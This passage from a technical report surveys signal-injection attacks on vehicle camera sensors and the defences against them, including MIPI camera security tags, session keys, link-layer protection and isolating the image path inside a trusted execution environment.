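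Interference can also alter brightness values before the sensor converts them into numbers. The converter samples the voltage at regular intervals. If the interference swings up and down at almost a whole multiple of that rate, each sample catches it at a slightly later point in its cycle, and together the samples trace a slow ripple. This effect is called aliasing. If the ripple repeats 150 times per second and the camera takes 50 frames per second, each frame contains

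150 / 50 = 3 horizontal stripes.

A faster ripple fits several cycles into one row and produces vertical or diagonal stripes. If the ripple is not synchronised with the frames, the pattern drifts from one frame to the next.

CCD sensors, an older type still common in scientific and industrial cameras, are an exception to the rule that attackers cannot insert chosen pictures. They send pixels to the converter one after another, so an attacker can draw a shape by varying the strength of the interference at the right moments. Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *GhostShot* with 15 commercial CCD cameras in their original housings. From 7 centimetres away, they inserted images of cars and people into dark scenes, and three detectors recognised them in 96.7 to 100 per cent of cases. This was a targeted fabrication attack, and it gave the attacker the most precise control in any of these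 experiments.

The attack still depended on timing and signal strength. A camera that takes 50 frames of 976 × 582 pixels per second reads about 28 million pixels per second, or one every 35 nanoseconds. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) note in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* that higher frame rates and resolutions require faster radio equipment, which may make fine detail harder to insert. Interference cannot brighten a pixel already at maximum brightness, and too strong a signal can overexpose the whole picture or interrupt communication. Ren and colleagues saw no similar effect in CMOS cameras, so their result does not show that an attacker could insert a false pedestrian into the image from a typical vehicle camera.

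CMOS sensors are also vulnerable. In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues placed an antenna about 5 centimetres from a CMOS camera's cable and used a 3-watt amplifier. Translucent red, green and blue bands appeared across the picture, although no packets were lost. In 93 street scenes, this untargeted attack lowered the mAP of six detectors by 11 to 23 per cent. The researchers think the signal probably reached the sensor's pixels directly, but have not confirmed the cause.

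*CamPI* (2026) attacks the camera through its power supply. The attacker adds a signal to the supply, which causes stripes in the picture. A simulation predicts the stripes from the signal's settings, and an optimisation method searches for the settings that most mislead a neural network. The search works for both white-box and black-box attacks. In the white-box tests, which were apparently simulated, the attack changed the labels given by seven image classifiers in 96.8 per cent of cases on average. Any wrong label counted as a success in these tests. Some targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen label, also worked when the network already treated the true and chosen classes as similar.

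Physical experiments confirmed that the optimised stripes can disrupt image recognition, and the basic injection worked on six commercial cameras, four of them CMOS. *CamPI* reports results for classifiers, not detectors, so its high success rate is weak evidence about whether a detector would miss a pedestrian. The attacker needs access to the power line but doesn't need to be near the lens. In a car whose coaxial cable carries both video and power, an attacker might reach both from one access point, but such a link would need its own test.

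### Which protections apply

Distance helps a great deal. Ren and colleagues use a standard formula for radio in open space: if an attack works at distance d₀ with power P₀, it needs

P = (d / d₀)² × P₀

to have the same effect at distance d. Moving from 8 centimetres to 2 metres therefore takes 625 times the power. The real factor is probably larger, because fields fade faster than this close to an antenna, though a directional antenna can make up part of the difference. Current evidence supports a threat from a device fixed beside the camera much more than one from a passing car.

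A metal shield around the cable and electronics reduces the interference that reaches them. Jiang and colleagues exposed one part of a camera system at a time while shielding the others, and the stripes appeared only when the cable was exposed. Shielding only the camera may therefore leave the weakest point unprotected. Five of their eight cameras had sealed housings, and all five were vulnerable. Zhang, Cheung and colleagues point out that openings for cables weaken a shield, and that weight and size limit its use. An assessor should test the finished product with its cable attached.

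A filter on the power supply can block the route that *CamPI* uses, and a low-pass filter in front of the sensor's converter can remove interference that changes faster than the pixels do. After conversion it is too late to filter, because the ripple looks like ordinary variation in brightness. Interference on the data wires is hard to filter because it can occupy the same frequencies as the image data. Differential signalling helps, but only against interference that affects both wires equally. The receiver can also limit the damage by leaving a lost row empty or rejecting the frame, instead of moving the later rows up.

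A MAC can reveal that interference has changed an image, but it does not reduce the interference. Oyama and colleagues recommend computing one on the sensor and checking it before the classifier uses the image. The same Japanese group has designed such a MAC, and MIPI's security specifications also provide for authenticating image data. The last column of the table is inferred from where each change occurs.

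| Attack | Access or distance | Choice of effect | Would a MAC computed in the sensor expose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oyama and colleagues | Device attached to the data wires | Targeted, with a planted backdoor | Yes |
| Jiang and colleagues | 15 to 82 mm, over 30 cm in one set-up | Mostly untargeted | Yes, because rows are damaged or missing |
| Zhang, Wang and colleagues | About 5 cm | Untargeted | Probably not |
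| Ren and colleagues, CCD only | 7 cm in the detector tests | Targeted | No |
| *CamPI* | Access to the power supply | Mostly untargeted | Probably not |

A message authentication code (MAC) can detect only changes made after it is computed. If interference alters the brightness values before the sensor computes the MAC, the altered picture passes the check. If the serialiser computes the MAC instead of the sensor, changes to the data bits on the wires between the two chips also go undetected. Computing the MAC in the sensor exposes those changes, but an attacker who keeps disturbing the wires can still make every frame fail the check, so the vehicle loses the picture instead of receiving a false one.

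Changes inside the sensor need a different check. Many sensors measure the black level with a border of pixels that no light reaches. Ren and colleagues suggest monitoring these pixels, because an unusual signal there cannot come from the scene. An attacker with good timing might avoid disturbing these pixels, so the check needs testing against attackers who know about it.

An attacker can also cause faults after the receiver has verified the frame. In *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) used electromagnetic pulses and voltage glitches to disturb a small processor while it ran an image classifier. The faults changed values inside the network and triggered a backdoor the attacker had planted earlier. Such an attack can leave the camera image untouched, so neither a MAC nor a recording of the frames would reveal it.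 Protection against it has to cover the processor and the model's origin as well as the camera link.

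## Authenticating image data from the sensor onward

Most attacks on the link work because the receiver cannot tell the camera's data from anyone else's. A message authentication code (MAC) on each image solves this in principle, but both ends need a key, and the calculation has to fit on a small chip that must stay cool.

The main security standard for CSI-2 cameras is the MIPI Camera Security Framework. It has four parts, shown below with their dates from MIPI Alliance's list of current specifications.

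| Specification | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Camera Service Extensions (CSE) v2.0 | 19 April 2024 | Tags and optional encryption for image data |
| Camera Security v1.0 | 23 August 2024 | Identity checks and session keys |
| Camera Security Profiles v1.0 | 23 August 2024 | Common sets of options, so that products work together |
| Command and Control Interface Service Extensions (CCISE) v1.0 | 17 November 2025 (released in December) | Tags and optional encryption for control commands |

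Only members of the MIPI Alliance can read the specifications. The alliance's public material includes articles and a white paper, *A Guide to the MIPI Camera Security Framework for Automotive Applications*. Pisipati and Elias, in *Enhancing Automotive Security and Safety through CSEv2.0 Test Vector Validation*, give more technical detail, including worked calculations. They work for Synopsys, a chip design company, and NVIDIA. Nonmembers will have to ask the camera's supplier about details these sources don't cover.

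### Identifying the camera

When the vehicle starts, the computer must check that a genuine camera is on the other end of the link. The MIPI Security Framework does this with the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which the industry body DMTF designed for uses such as IT infrastructure. MIPI Alliance's *Introducing the MIPI Security Framework* describes two kinds of credential, certificates and pre-shared keys.

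With a certificate, the sensor holds a private key, and its manufacturer vouches for the matching public key. The computer sends a random number, the sensor signs it, and the computer checks the signature with the public key. Replaying an earlier exchange fails because the random number is new each time. With a pre-shared key, both ends hold the same secret and show this by computing a MAC. A MAC takes less computation than a signature, but someone has to load the secret into both ends, and again after a workshop replaces the camera. If the manufacturer uses one secret for a whole product line, an attacker who extracts it from a second-hand camera can impersonate any other camera in the line.

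The identity check stops a counterfeit or substituted camera that lacks valid credentials. Without it, the computer might set up a protected session with the attacker's device, which could then attach valid tags to false frames.

A certificate shows that a camera is genuine, but not that it belongs in this car or faces the road. An attacker could install a genuine camera from another vehicle, or put the original in front of a screen. The computer can detect the replacement if it has stored the original camera's unique identity, but no cryptographic check can detect the screen.

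The framework allows one-way or mutual authentication. If only the sensor proves its identity, an attacker's device might pose as the computer and send the sensor commands over the control channel.

### Agreeing on session keys

An identity check alone does not protect images. A device in the cable can relay the computer's challenges to the genuine sensor, return the sensor's responses, and start changing frames after the check ends. To prevent this, the sensor and computer use the same exchange to agree on session keys that the device cannot obtain.

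SPDM builds on Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects web traffic, and can use the same kind of key exchange. Here is a toy version with the public numbers 5 and 23. The sensor picks the secret number 7 and sends the remainder of 5⁷ divided by 23, which is 17. The computer picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³ divided by 23, which is 10. Each end raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and again keeps the remainder:

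10⁷ mod 23 = 17³ mod 23 = 14.

Both ends now have 14, although neither sent it. To find 14, a device that saw 17 and 10 would have to work out one of the secrets, which is easy here but impractical with the very large numbers in real systems. The device could instead try to run a separate exchange with each end. The sensor's signature prevents this because it also covers the exchanged numbers, and the device cannot produce that signature for its own numbers.

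New keys for each session also stop replays from earlier journeys. If frame numbers restart when the car does and the key stays the same, an attacker can record frame 5,000 today and send it as frame 5,000 tomorrow with a valid tag. Some researchers have proposed deriving keys from tiny manufacturing differences between sensors, but these keys would still need to change each session.

### Computing the tag

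The framework offers two ways to compute a tag, both based on AES, a standard cipher that scrambles 16 bytes at a time under a secret key. AES-CMAC combines each 16-byte block of data, Mᵢ, with the previous result and encrypts the outcome:

Cᵢ = AES(Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ).

The operation ⊕ compares two values bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. The last block also includes an extra value derived from the key, and the result for that block is the tag. A change anywhere in the data therefore alters the tag unpredictably.

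AES-GMAC replaces most of the encryption with a special kind of multiplication by a secret value H, which comes from the key:

Xᵢ = (Xᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Mᵢ) · H.

It then combines the last result with an encrypted number N, which the sensor must use only once for each key. If N repeats for two different messages, an attacker can work out H from the two tags and forge new tags.

A frame of 2,354,176 bytes contains 147,136 blocks, so a camera running at 20 frames per second must process 2.9 million blocks per second. CMAC has to finish each block before starting the next, while GMAC's multiplications can be split among several circuits. MIPI Alliance recommends CMAC for sensors with limited hardware, typically below 2 gigabits per second, and GMAC for faster sensors with dedicated circuits. The camera in Peri and Wool's car produces 377 megabits per second, well within the CMAC range. A recent Sony sensor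 with 3848 × 2168 pixels at 45 frames per second produces 3.0 gigabits per second even at one byte per pixel, which puts it in the GMAC range.

Buyers should check that the camera and the computer support the same authentication method. According to Pisipati and Elias, the minimum is GMAC with a 128-bit key and a 16-byte tag, and the primary profiles do not include CMAC. A camera that supports only CMAC may therefore not work with a computer that implements only those profiles.

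The framework's encryption method, AES-CTR, hides the picture but does not by itself prevent changes. Flipping a bit in the encrypted data flips the same bit in the decrypted picture, so an attacker who can guess a pixel's value can change it to a value of their choice. Every standard variant with encryption that Pisipati and Elias list also includes an authentication tag.

### Checking the tag and the frame number

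By checking the tag, the receiver can detect the replaced frames, false stripes, pasted signs and universal perturbations in the published attacks, as long as the attacker changes the image after the sensor computes the tag and before the receiver checks it. The tag gives no protection if it is not checked. The computer must also reject frames that have no tag, or an attacker can avoid detection by removing it.

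To catch replays, the receiver also has to check the frame number. With GMAC, the sensor builds N from header information. In Pisipati and Elias's worked example, N appears to include a 16-bit frame number and a 24-bit additional frame number. At 20 frames per second, the 16-bit number alone would start again after

65,536 / 20 = 3,277 seconds, or about 55 minutes.

An attacker could then replay frames from earlier in the same journey. If the two numbers work as a single 40-bit counter, its values don't repeat for more than 1,700 years.

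A counter still does not show how old a frame is. Suppose a device holds each frame one millisecond longer than the last. After 300 frames, or 15 seconds, the picture is 0.3 seconds late, and a car travelling at 50 km/h moves more than four metres during that 0.3-second delay. The device only has to store about six frames, or 14 MB. Every tag is valid, each frame number is one higher than the last, and a timeout that only looks for gaps may not react. The computer can catch the delay by comparing the frame numbers with its own clock, or by checking a timestamp that the tag covers.

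### Protecting the control channel

An attacker who can alter the I2C commands that set exposure and gain can make a genuine sensor produce a useless picture. For example, a very long exposure turns a bright road white, and the sensor still attaches a valid tag to the frame. In the Ethernet attacks by PlaxidityX and by Peri and Wool, the attacker also used commands to stop the real camera.

CCISE v1.0 adds tags and optional encryption to these commands from the computer to the sensor, according to MIPI Alliance's *What's New in MIPI Security*. It came out more than a year and a half after CSE v2.0, so a camera built to the 2024 specifications may protect its images but not its commands. The assessor should ask whether the camera protects both.

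Rota describes a method from the sensor company onsemi in which the sensor sends MACs for important settings in extra rows with the video. The computer can then verify which exposure and gain the sensor used. This reveals a false setting, but the sensor may already have taken pictures with it. CCISE lets the sensor reject the command instead.

The security settings need protection too, because one of CSE's levels provides no integrity protection. In MIPI's design, the two ends read and write these settings through the secure session, so a device in the cable cannot switch the protection off unnoticed.

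### Why a functional-safety checksum does not help

CSE also has fault-detection functions, including a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a frame counter and a timeout. A camera's data sheet may list these beside the security functions, but they do not stop an interposition attack. *Cyberattacks and Countermeasures For In-Vehicle Networks* (2020) describes the same limit of the CRC on a car's CAN bus.

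An attacker does not even need to read the whole message to correct its CRC. Take a three-bit CRC with the divisor 1011. The message 1101 leaves the remainder 001. If the attacker flips the third bit, the message becomes 1111. The change by itself, 0010, leaves the remainder 110, and

001 ⊕ 110 = 111,

which is the correct CRC for 1111. The attacker calculated it from the old CRC and the change alone. Real CRCs are longer, but the same shortcut works.

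MIPI Alliance's *CSE Adds Functional Safety to Automotive Image Sensor Data Streams* says that a CRC and a message counter for control commands can detect messages "accidentally or maliciously altered by a small number of bits." For malicious changes, this is true only if the attacker leaves the old CRC in place.

A CRC is still useful alongside a MAC. According to MIPI Alliance, the sensor applies security before functional safety, so the receiver can check for transmission errors before it checks the tag. A frame with a correct CRC and a wrong tag suggests tampering or a key problem, because random noise would almost always make both checks fail. A wrong CRC could be accidental or deliberate, since Jiang and colleagues' interference attack also made the checksum fail.

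### One tag per row or one per frame

A manufacturer can choose how often the sensor sends a tag. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI CSI-2 Security Forum Kicks Off 2023 Education Program* (2023) mentions six tag modes that work with two ways of packaging the security data. Service Extensions Packet (SEP) can add a tag to each message, each type of data or each frame. Frame-Based Service Extensions Data (FSED) is generally simpler, but it supports only one tag per frame and adds at most three packets to a frame.

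A CSI-2 message usually carries one row of pixels. For a frame with 1,216 rows, a 16-byte tag on every row adds

1216 × 16 = 19,456 bytes,

or about 19 KB. This is 0.8 per cent of a 2.35 MB frame. SEP's other header and footer fields add somewhat more. One tag for the whole frame adds 16 bytes, or 0.0007 per cent.

Sending one tag per frame instead of one per row saves data but delays the detection of tampering. If the sensor spreads its readout over the full 50 milliseconds between frames, each row takes about 0.04 milliseconds. The receiver can reject a false row almost at once if every row has a tag, but with one tag per frame, it cannot check the top row until 50 milliseconds later.

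This delay often matters little, because a detector normally needs the whole picture before it can start. If hardware processes the data as it arrives, the check finishes soon after the last row. If software waits for the complete frame and then checks it at 1 GB per second, the check adds about 2.4 milliseconds. An image signal processor (ISP) that starts on the first rows has to process unverified data, so the computer must hold back the finished picture until the check succeeds. The computer should also not adjust the exposure based on an unverified frame.

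Tagging each row also shows which part of the picture changed, and one transmission error spoils a single row instead of the entire frame. But each tag must cover the frame number and the row's position, or an attacker could build a false picture by rearranging genuine rows. The 0.8 per cent overhead is modest for a camera with enough spare bandwidth. If bandwidth is tight or the sensor is simple, designers can use one tag per frame instead, which detects the same changes.

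### Leaving part of the frame unprotected

CSE allows a sensor to protect only some of its pixels. Pisipati and Elias list variants with different levels of protection. SV-1 tags the whole frame and uses encryption, SV-2 tags the whole frame without encryption, SV-3 protects selected rows, SV-4 protects selected blocks of pixels, and SV-5 provides no protection. The two ends agree in advance where the pattern of selected pixels starts and stops, and how much to keep or skip each time.

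The main reason for partial protection is heat. Hawkes and Wietfeldt, in *Security framework protects automotive image sensor data*, argue that it saves power and keeps the sensor cooler, which preserves image quality. In *New Camera Security Framework Addresses Security Requirements for Automotive* (2025), they also mention limited network bandwidth. The bandwidth argument is weaker for a camera like the one above, where even a tag on every row adds less than 1 per cent to the data.

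If a manufacturer left the top 300 rows unprotected because they mostly show sky, an attacker could insert a false red light there and every tag would still be valid. In Peri and Wool's experiments, the detector reliably recognised a false red light that occupied only 65 rows.

Spreading the protection evenly across the image helps, but may not be enough. If the sensor protects one row in four, an attacker who inserts a stop sign 135 rows high can change about 101 of those rows, leaving a sign with thin stripes of real scenery across it. Whether the detector still detects a stop sign depends on its design and on how the ISP blends neighbouring rows.

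Small perturbations can also survive. Imagine that the sensor protects every other row of a finished colour picture, and the computer then halves the picture by averaging blocks of 2 × 2 pixels. The attacker can change only two pixels in each block. To change the average by 8, they change each of those pixels by 16:

(0 + 0 + 16 + 16) / 4 = 8.

The attacker needs a larger change in each pixel, but the detector receives the same perturbation. If the computer instead shrinks the picture by keeping every other row, it could give the detector only the unprotected rows. On a raw image, the ISP mixes the rows first, which makes the effect harder to control.

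A pattern that the attacker could not predict would be much stronger. If the sensor protected a random half of the rows in every frame, someone who changed ten rows would escape detection only about once in a thousand frames:

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

However, the keep and skip settings suggest a regular pattern. An owner or workshop could find it by changing one row at a time and noting which frames the computer rejects.

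Protecting every pixel is safer for a camera whose images can make the vehicle brake or steer. If that would generate too much heat, the assessor can test partial protection by altering all the unprotected pixels in recorded frames and running the vehicle's own ISP and detector on them.

### End-to-end and link-layer protection

A manufacturer can also protect each connection separately. On Ethernet, the usual standard is MACsec. According to *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025), the sender uses a shared key to compute a tag over the message, the addresses and a freshness value that prevents replays. The device at the other end of the connection checks the tag and, if it is a switch, forwards the data with a new tag.

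The data is therefore unprotected inside every switch or bridge. MIPI Alliance's *MIPI Camera Security Framework* contrasts this with protection that runs from "silicon to silicon", meaning from the sensor chip to the main processor. The table shows what this means for an attacker, inferred from where each kind of protection starts and ends.

| Where the attacker changes the image | Link-layer protection on the cable | Tag from sensor to processor |
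|---|---|---|
| Inside the sensor, before it computes the tag | Missed | Missed |
| Wires between the sensor and the serialiser | Missed | Detected |
| The cable | Detected | Detected |
| Inside a bridge or switch | Missed | Detected |
| Wires between the deserialiser and the processor | Missed | Detected |
| The computer's memory, after the check | Missed | Missed |

Peri and Wool's attacker controls another unit on the car's Ethernet, which may hold a valid MACsec key for its own connection to the switch. The unit can send packets with the camera's address as their source, and the switch will verify that they came from the unit and forward them with a new tag. To stop this, the switch must also check that each unit uses only its own address. If all the units share one key, any of them can produce a tag that looks like the camera's.

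Link-layer protection is still useful because it can protect the cable to an older camera that has no MAC function, and it covers all the traffic on the link. If the sensor and the processor both have the cable interface built in, no bridges are needed, and link-layer protection covers almost the same path as an end-to-end tag.

With end-to-end tags, a bridge can combine several camera streams on one cable, but it cannot crop or compress a picture without making the tag invalid. MIPI's new format for carrying CSI-2 over Ethernet should let the sensor's tags pass through a switch unchanged. A GigE Vision camera like the one in Peri and Wool's car does not use CSI-2 on the network, so it would need a different method.

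A false bridge could delay or drop frames even if they carry an end-to-end tag. This is a reason to authenticate the SerDes chips too, as Hawkes and Wietfeldt recommend.

The framework protects images inside one vehicle but does not prove their authenticity to outsiders. *Signing Right Away* states its goal as giving the receiver authentic data within a closed system. The sensor and the computer share the session key, so either could have produced a given tag. An investigator with a recorded frame and a valid tag cannot rule out that the car's own computer forged it. A digital signature from the sensor could settle this, because only the sensor holds the private key. The tag also does not protect the frame after the receiver has checked it, unless the check and the detector both run in a protected part of the processor, such as a trusted execution environment.

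### The faster start-up revisions

The identity check and key exchange take time, but drivers expect a reversing camera to work almost immediately. A manufacturer may be tempted to accept untagged frames until the secure session is ready. This would let an attacker tamper with frames for a short time at every start, and perhaps more often if they can restart the camera by briefly cutting its power.

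The MIPI Alliance planned to shorten the wait in 2026 with an optional mode that halves the number of handshake operations. Sensors could support both the old and new modes, and some processors would need only a software update. The alliance scheduled version 1.1 of Camera Security and its profiles for mid-2026, followed by CSE v2.1 and a new CSE Exchange Format.

None of these had appeared in its list of current specifications by mid-November 2026. The list still showed version 1.0 of Camera Security and its profiles, and version 2.0 of CSE, although it included other specifications from September. A manufacturer designing a camera at that point had to meet the camera's required start-up time using the original handshake.

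### What sensor companies offer

Cameras had security measures before the MIPI framework. Pisipati and Elias write that the industry traditionally relied on its own measures in camera software or SerDes protocols. According to onsemi (2023), the company began adding security features to selected driver-assistance sensors in 2018. These sensors can prove their identity with a certificate chain or a pre-shared key, and they use MACs to authenticate video and important settings. The vehicle's processor determines the response when a check fails.

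Sony Semiconductor Solutions (2025) announced the IMX828, an automotive sensor with a built-in A-PHY interface. Sony lists camera verification with public-key cryptography, detection of altered images and authentication of control communication as optional features, so a particular camera with this sensor may not have them. Sony does not say in the announcement whether these features follow CSE v2.0. A Sony release for an in-cabin sensor, published by Automotive World, also lists similar features as optional.

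A third sensor company, OMNIVISION (2025), does name the standard and describes its OX08D20 as matching CSE 2.0. Samples were due in November 2025 and mass production in the last quarter of 2026, so cars with this sensor would only start to appear at the end of 2026.

The receiving chip has to support the framework too. *Securing Camera Data* (Neustadter and Kalra, 2026) presents a Synopsys design that chip makers can build into their processors. The design handles up to 16 independent security configurations, so each camera can have its own keys. An attacker who extracts the key from one camera then cannot forge images from the others.

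These announcements show that the parts exist, but not how many vehicles use them. No company appears to have published figures on how often manufacturers enable the security features. NVIDIA's *SIPL Camera Application Developer Guide* includes an option to disable sensor authentication in a sample program. This option is useful during development and is not evidence about production cars, but it shows that the same hardware can run with or without the check. An assessor therefore needs to see the settings of the vehicle as sold.

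## Isolating the path from the receiver to the detector

A valid tag shows that a frame was intact when the receiving computer checked it. Malware on that computer can still skip the check and report success for every frame, or wait until a frame passes and then change it in memory. Changing the frame takes very little time. To paste a false stop sign of 135 × 135 pixels into a finished colour picture, a program has to overwrite

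135 × 135 × 3 = 54,675 bytes,

which takes about 0.05 milliseconds at 1 GB per second, a thousandth of the time between frames at 20 frames per second. The designer therefore has to control which programs and devices can write to the image at every stage after the camera link.

| Stage on the host | Isolation measure | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | Only a trusted execution environment (TEE) can configure the receiving hardware | Changes made before the sensor computed the tag |
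| Memory buffer | Memory access control for devices and programs | Any device or program that has permission to write there |
| ISP | Protected settings, with output to protected memory | Bugs in the ISP's own software, and false settings from a compromised but authorised program |
| Driver | A small, restricted driver inside the TEE | Bugs in that driver |
| Middleware | Authenticated and encrypted messages | Changes made before the sending program hands over the message |
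| Detector | Detector and model inside the TEE | The list of objects after it leaves the TEE |

Memory access control matters because receivers, ISPs and graphics chips write to memory without going through the main processor. An input–output memory management unit (IOMMU) restricts each device to the regions assigned to it. Many Arm processors have a similar control in TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world for the main operating system and a secure world for the TEE. *Minimum Viable Device Drivers for ARM TrustZone* (Guo and Lin, 2022) describes how an address space controller can reserve a device's registers and memory for the secure world, so that the main operating system cannot reach them.

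Secure boot supports all of these measures by verifying a digital signature on each piece of system software before the processor starts it. This prevents an attacker from permanently replacing the driver or the TEE, but it does not stop malware that exploits a bug after start-up.

### Why the sensor's tag ends at the ISP

The ISP changes pixels in normal operation. If its white balance multiplies a red value of 80 by 1.5, the result is 120, and the sensor's tag no longer matches the image. A program that checked the tag after this step could not tell ordinary processing from an attack. The host therefore has to check the tag against the raw image before the ISP changes it, and use isolation to protect every step after that check.

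The TEE could also compute a new tag over the finished picture for the detector to check. The tag would reveal any changes made after that, but it is only as trustworthy as the ISP and its settings. If an attacker could make the ISP brighten every picture to plain white, the white pictures would still get valid tags.

### An adapter in place of the camera

*Signing Right Away* describes a problem it calls "garbage in, gospel out," which arises when the host protects its output but not its input. An attacker can disconnect the camera and use a commercial HDMI-to-CSI-2 adapter to play a video from a computer into the same connector. A phone or camera that signs its pictures would then sign the false video as its own.

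Its proposed chain of trust starts with a handshake, encryption and tags much like those in the MIPI framework, so the processor would reject an adapter without valid credentials. A TEE decrypts and checks each frame, converts it from raw to JPEG in isolated memory, and signs the file with a key that never leaves the TEE. The key is confined this way because the security company ElcomSoft extracted signing keys from the firmware of Canon and Nikon cameras.

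In the proposal, the encrypted stream passes through the ISP before the TEE decrypts it, but an ISP cannot demosaic or denoise encrypted pixels. The TEE would have to do that work itself, and the paper does not measure how fast it could. The signed file is also meant for outsiders such as courts and newspapers. A detector that read the picture from ordinary memory would have to verify the signature itself, or it could miss changes malware made after signing.

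### A complete design from sensor to classifier

*Implementation of an Image Tampering Detection System with a CMOS Image Sensor* (Oyama, Hagizaki and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that covers the path from the pixels to the neural network. The sensor computes a MAC, and the host checks it inside OP-TEE, an open-source TEE for Arm processors. An image classifier would also run there, and only its result would leave the TEE. The design addresses three threats: tampering on the link, as in the group's earlier fault-injection attack; malware that alters images or skips the MAC check; and malware that steals keys or changes the network's parameters.

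**The key** comes from small differences between the sensor's transistors. Many image sensors have no permanent memory for a secret, and writing one into each sensor during manufacture adds cost. In a special mode, the sensor compares 704 pairs of neighbouring pixels and records a 1 or a 0 for each pair. Before deployment, the host stores this 704-bit response in the TEE's protected storage.

Electrical noise flips a few bits each time the sensor repeats the measurement, so the two ends need a way to agree on the same response. In a three-bit version, suppose the host has stored 101 but the sensor now reads 100. The sensor picks a random bit, here 1, repeats it as 111, and sends

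111 ⊕ 100 = 011.

The host combines this with its stored response:

011 ⊕ 101 = 110.

Most of these bits are 1, so the host corrects the result to 111 and recovers the new reading:

011 ⊕ 111 = 100.

Someone who sees only 011 cannot tell whether the sensor read 100 or 011. Both ends then hash the new reading to get the key. The real system uses 22 groups of 32 bits and can correct up to seven errors in each group. In 132,000 trials, no group had more than four errors. Oyama and colleagues calculate that the two ends would fail to agree on a key less than once in a million attempts, though they ran these trials in only one environment.

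**The MAC** has to fit on a chip that cannot store a whole frame. The image has 480 × 640 pixels of 10 bits each:

480 × 640 × 10 = 3,072,000 bits, or about 3 Mbit.

The design avoids this memory by hashing pixels as the sensor reads them out. The hash function takes 576 bits at a time (57 pixels plus 6 bits of padding), so the sensor needs only 576 bits of extra memory instead of 3 Mbit. Reading 57 pixels takes 57 clock cycles. The paper gives 26 cycles for hashing them, although its own subtraction implies 31. With either figure, the hash finishes before the next block is ready.

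The 512-bit MAC takes up 52 pixels, or 0.017 per cent of the image. The sensor sends it in place of unused border pixels, so the frame does not grow.

### How fast is it, and how much was built?

Oyama and colleagues use cycle counts to show that the hash keeps pace with the readout, but they don't report how long the check on the host takes or how many frames per second the whole system could handle. Haider and Rinner (2018), in *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things*, describe an older complete system, their group's TrustEYE camera, which protected images next to the sensor and reached 9 frames per second at 320 × 240 pixels.

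The prototype for *Signing Right Away* was much slower per pixel. It needed about 10 million cycles to compute a tag for a frame of 1920 × 1232 pixels, or 4.2 cycles per pixel. At 30 frames per second, that requires a clock of at least 300 MHz, which was too fast for the programmable chip it used. *Signing Right Away* concludes that general-purpose programmable chips cannot do this work in real time without dedicated circuits. However, Oyama and colleagues also used a programmable chip, and their circuit accepts one pixel per cycle. At that rate, the same video would need a clock of only about 71 MHz, so the bottleneck may have been the module that computed the tags in the prototype rather than programmable chips in general.

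Much of Oyama and colleagues' design remains to be built.

| Part | Design | Prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Key and MAC calculation | On the sensor chip | On a programmable chip beside the sensor |
| Connection to the host | MIPI link into the secure world | USB into the normal world |
| MAC check | In the secure world | In the secure world |
| Image classifier | In the secure world | Not included |
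| Secure boot and remote attestation | Possible additions | Not included |
| Threats tested | All three | Tampering on the link only |

Remote attestation would let an outside party verify which software the host is running. To simulate tampering on the link, the researchers changed part of the image after the programmable chip had computed the MAC. The check correctly failed for both sizes of altered area they tried and passed for an unaltered image.

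The experiment shows that the MAC works, but it does not test the isolation. Frames entered through the normal world, and the secure world sent the result of its check back to the normal world. Malware there could not have forged a valid MAC, but it could have discarded frames or ignored a failed check.

The published design also describes no protection against replay. Its MAC covers the pixels but no counter. A device in the cable could even record the key-agreement message and the frames from one journey and replay them on another, and the host would derive the old key and accept the old frames. To prevent this, the host could send a new random number at each start for both ends to use in deriving the key, and the sensor could include a frame counter in the data the MAC covers.

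### Getting a camera driver into the TEE

In Oyama and colleagues' design, the secure world must operate the camera, which is harder than reserving the camera hardware for it. Guo and Lin found that popular TEE systems, including OP-TEE, still had no camera drivers after almost a decade of development. Moving a complete Linux driver into the TEE can bring in hundreds of thousands of lines of operating-system code. A bug in that code could give an attacker access to the part of the computer that the TEE is supposed to protect.

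Instead, they proposed recording what a full driver does. A developer runs the driver on a trusted machine and logs each exchange with the camera hardware. A program of about 1,000 lines in the TEE later replays the exchanges with new image data. If the camera responds unexpectedly, the program resets it and tries again.

On a Raspberry Pi 3, this method captured 2.1 frames per second from a CSI-2 camera, 2.7 times slower than the normal driver. A car travelling at 50 km/h would move 6.6 metres between frames. Guo and Lin aimed at uses such as surveillance, where one frame per second can be enough. Their result shows that a TEE can operate a camera with little code, but not that this method is fast enough for driving. A manufacturer with access to the chip's internal documentation could write a small driver that runs faster, but at greater cost.

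### How ROS 2 passes images

On robots, the camera driver and the detector are often separate programs. In ROS 2, the current generation of the Robot Operating System, the camera program publishes images under a named topic and the detector subscribes to it. The messages usually travel through middleware based on the Data Distribution Service (DDS) standard. Fast DDS is the default middleware in the May 2026 release, according to the ROS 2 documentation's *Release Lyrical Luth*.

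An image's route depends on where the sending and receiving components run. Within one process, Fast DDS by default lets the publisher call the subscriber directly, as eProsima's *Intra-process delivery* explains. Between processes on one computer, Fast DDS can use shared memory (eProsima's *Shared Memory Transport*). Between computers, the image crosses a network. The May 2026 release of ROS 2 makes it easier to move data to and from a graphics processor without extra copies, according to Open Robotics' *ROS 2 Lyrical Luth Released!*. These shortcuts save time with large images, but network security alone cannot protect images that take them. The designer also has to know which programs can write to the shared memory and the graphics memory.

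ROS 2's security extensions, SROS 2, verify each participant's identity with a certificate, restrict which topics it can read or write, and encrypt and authenticate messages with AES-GCM (Fazzari, 2019, *ROS 2 DDS-Security integration*). Without them, any program that can reach the robot's network can publish images under the camera's topic name. *RIPA* (2026) inserted false lidar readings into simulated robots in this way, and notes that SROS 2 prevents the unauthorised publishing the attack depends on.

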